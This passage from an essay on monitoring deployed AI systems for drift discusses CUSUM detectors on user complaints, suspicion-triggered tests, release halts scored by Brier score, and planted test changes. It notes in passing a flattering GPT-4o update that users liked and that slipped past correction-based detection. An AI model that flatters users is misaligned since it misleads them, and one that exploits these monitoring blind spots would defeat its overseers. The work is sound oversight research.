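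Reviewers can also be wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. An alarm can also influence the person who checks it. In a mammography study that the paper cites, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

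Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the AI's verdict from the auditors. To check for drift in the same way, a company could give reviewers old and new replies in random order, from streams with and without an alarm. If reviewers report changes just as often in the streams without an alarm, their confirmation of an alarm is weak evidence of drift.

People also need to check a sample of the streams that raise no alarm. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images. The same method works for streams without alarms, but it takes many audits to show that faults are rare. If staff audit 60 of these streams at random and find nothing wrong, up to 5% of them could still have a fault. The audit must also examine more than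 the score that the detector uses, or it will miss the same faults.

### Counting user reports

User reports can go into a detector like any other score. Suppose a company normally receives 40 complaints a day and wants to detect a rise to 60. If complaints arrive independently, the CUSUM for a count $x_t$ is

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + x_t \log\frac{60}{40} - (60-40)\right).$$

Each complaint adds 0.41 to the total, and each day subtracts 20. The total falls by about 4 on a normal day and rises by about 4 on a day with 60 complaints. With a threshold high enough for at least 1,000 days between false alarms, the alarm comes about two days after the rise. Because use of the service varies, the company should scale both complaint rates to the number of sessions.

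Users read what others write, however, so their complaints don't arrive independently. If every two complaints prompt one more on average, a steady 40 a day consists of 20 spontaneous complaints and 20 prompted by others, and the standard deviation doubles from about 6 to 13. A day with 60 or more complaints would come about once in 500 days if complaints were independent, but with this much imitation it comes on about 7% of days, and the CUSUM above would raise false alarms constantly. Counting each user only once a week helps a little, but the company still has to set the threshold from its own record of quiet periods.

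Records of what users do may be more reliable than complaints. Clinicians in a hospital reject or correct an AI system's output as part of their work, without having to fill in a form. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose running a CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output. A chatbot company could count how often users undo an edit or ask for a new answer.

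*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also lists clusters of clinicians' corrections among the signals to watch, along with IT tickets and reports of near misses. But it leaves senior clinicians and safety teams to distinguish random variation from drift. The urn and chart experiments suggest that people do this step worst, so a formula should do it instead.

Low reporting is a common objection to this design. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, who said it was hard to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently because doing so adds to their workload. The most common way of monitoring was to compare the AI's past results with the radiologists' reports by hand. A low reporting rate slows detection but doesn't distort it if the rate is steady. A changing rate is worse, because the count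 rises when a hospital reminds staff to report errors, and if staff tire of reporting, it can fall even when the AI has a real fault.

The rate at which users correct a model can change even when the model does not. For example, when clinicians tire of alerts and dismiss more of them, the correction rate rises. A detector that relies on user corrections also fails completely when users like the fault, as they seemed to in the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update.

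### A suspicion triggers a fixed test

People are often quick to suspect a change, and a company can make use of this if suspicions are easy to check. In this design, anyone who suspects a change writes down what seems different. This triggers a test whose size, scoring and threshold the company fixed long before, so nobody acts on an impression alone.

Suppose staff raise 20 suspicions a year and 4 of them are right. A test that detects 80% of real changes and has a 5% false-positive rate will confirm about 3 of the 4 and wrongly confirm about 1 of the other 16. A confirmed suspicion is then right 80% of the time, and an unconfirmed one only 5% of the time. The staff's suspicions are useful even though most are wrong, because one in five is a far higher rate of real change than a randomly chosen stream has on a randomly chosen day.

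The test needs prompts that could reveal the suspected change, so the company can't write all of them in advance. It can set the rest of the procedure in advance. For example, a colleague who hasn't seen the suspicious replies might write 200 prompts on the topic, the old and current versions would both answer them, and a grader who doesn't know which version is which would score the answers. A company that can no longer run the old version has to rely on saved replies to older prompts, which may not cover the topic.

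Choosing the measure after seeing the data defeats the purpose. The log analysis of Claude Code made this mistake by counting phrases picked from known failures. The search for goblins in ChatGPT's replies followed a better order, because people suspected the pattern before they counted it.

Two studies support this design, but only indirectly, because neither followed a report with a test. Furuya and colleagues found that people judge too early, so a test is necessary. The reports are still worth testing because Tan and colleagues found that they become more common as the real drop grows.

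The most likely failure is a test that misses what the person noticed. If someone finds Claude Code forgetful after a lunch break, a benchmark without pauses will show no problem, and the company may then dismiss a correct report. The test should therefore first reproduce the original complaint at least once. If it can't, the company should treat the suspicion as untested.

A smaller danger is that a person who is sure the model has gotten worse may ask for a new test every week until one comes back positive. At a 5% false-positive rate, 14 tests give an about even chance of at least one false positive. A betting test solves this problem because it stays valid however often someone checks the result.

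### Staff who can halt a release

Some impressions are too vague to test before a launch date. In this design, a company names a few people who can halt a release on qualitative evidence, and it later scores their judgment. The GPT-4o testers had such an impression but lacked the authority to halt the release.

A halt can be worthwhile even when it is probably mistaken. If the chance of a serious fault is 13%, a $1 million delay is justified if the fault it would prevent would cost more than about $8 million. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of that chance, which is why the scoring matters.

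The Brier score is a simple way to measure how accurate testers' predictions are. Each tester states the probability that a release has a serious fault, and the score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a fault and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. If one release in ten is faulty, someone who always says 10% averages 0.09 without looking at the model. A tester who says 60% for faulty releases and 5% for sound ones averages 0.018. One who says 60% for faulty releases and 50% for sound ones averages 0.24, which is worse than always saying 10%. This tester is still useful to the company, because they give faulty releases a higher probability than sound ones, and the company can learn that their 50% indicates a sound release.

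A halted release leaves a gap in the record. A company can narrow that gap by using the delay to test for the fault the tester suspected, or by having outside testers try the halted version. It also has to score the releases that staff let through, because otherwise the safest way for staff to keep a good record is never to halt anything.

Grove and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution about this design. Experts who overruled a formula would have made most of the predictions in their studies worse or no better. The design makes most sense in broken-leg cases, where the tester has seen something that no score covers. Asking testers for an example along with the probability would help to separate these cases from the others.

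I have found no company that publishes such a record, so the design's main weakness may be commercial. A halt costs money on a known date, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and, if the halt succeeds, never seen. Criteria set in advance make it harder to talk a tester out of a halt. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend such criteria for clinical AI. They say the hospital should restore the old version when clinical performance falls short, even if the AI judge's scores have improved.

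### Showing monitors the odds

All four designs depend on people who understand how noisy the scores are and how often real changes happen. The urn experiments showed that displaying both numbers is not enough to give people that understanding.

Experiments on alarms that show a confidence level have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe had every pilot use both a plain alarm and a three-level alert that could signal "maybe". They found no overall benefit from the three-level alert. Pilots responded faster with it when the tracking task was easy and more slowly when it was hard. Two earlier experiments they cite did find benefits. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither showing people the AI's confidence nor giving them explanations made a significant difference.

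A track record, such as "Of the last 83 alarms like this one, 10 were real," may be easier to use because the reader doesn't have to do any arithmetic. Tan and colleagues similarly recommend summarizing an aid's past performance so that people can connect scattered errors, though they did not test this. If the company knows the odds that an alarm is real and the cost of a review, it can also use a rule to decide which alarms reach a person.

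### Planting known changes

A company rarely knows which real changes its monitors missed, but it can test them by planting changes of its own. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray. Engineers could add replies from a slightly altered version of an AI model to the monitored stream, as long as no customer receives them. Kaplan's models trained on measured amounts of harmful advice and the altered models in TinyChange could both serve as templates.

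Planted changes show how long the detector takes in practice and whether the reviewer who receives the alarm confirms it or explains it away. As in blind trials of testers, some of the cases sent to reviewers should come from streams in which nothing changed. The experiment analyzed by Tan and colleagues included such cases. Without them, the participants' high detection rate with the 75% aid would have looked more impressive than it was.

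Estimating a detection rate precisely takes many planted changes. If staff catch 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Twenty planted changes are enough to discover that a monitor has stopped working, but not to compare two good reviewers.

In the example with 200 streams, planting 20 changes a year would also raise the share of alarms caused by a real or planted change from 12% to 29%. This might keep staff attentive, since compliance falls when most alarms are false. But two thirds of the alarms with a cause would then be drills, and staff might start to assume that a genuine fault is a drill too. The company should therefore keep a sealed list of planted changes that an engineer can check within minutes of confirming an alarm.

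Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of. However many they plant, a team may catch every planted rise in refusals and still not know whether it would notice a kind of fault nobody has anticipated.
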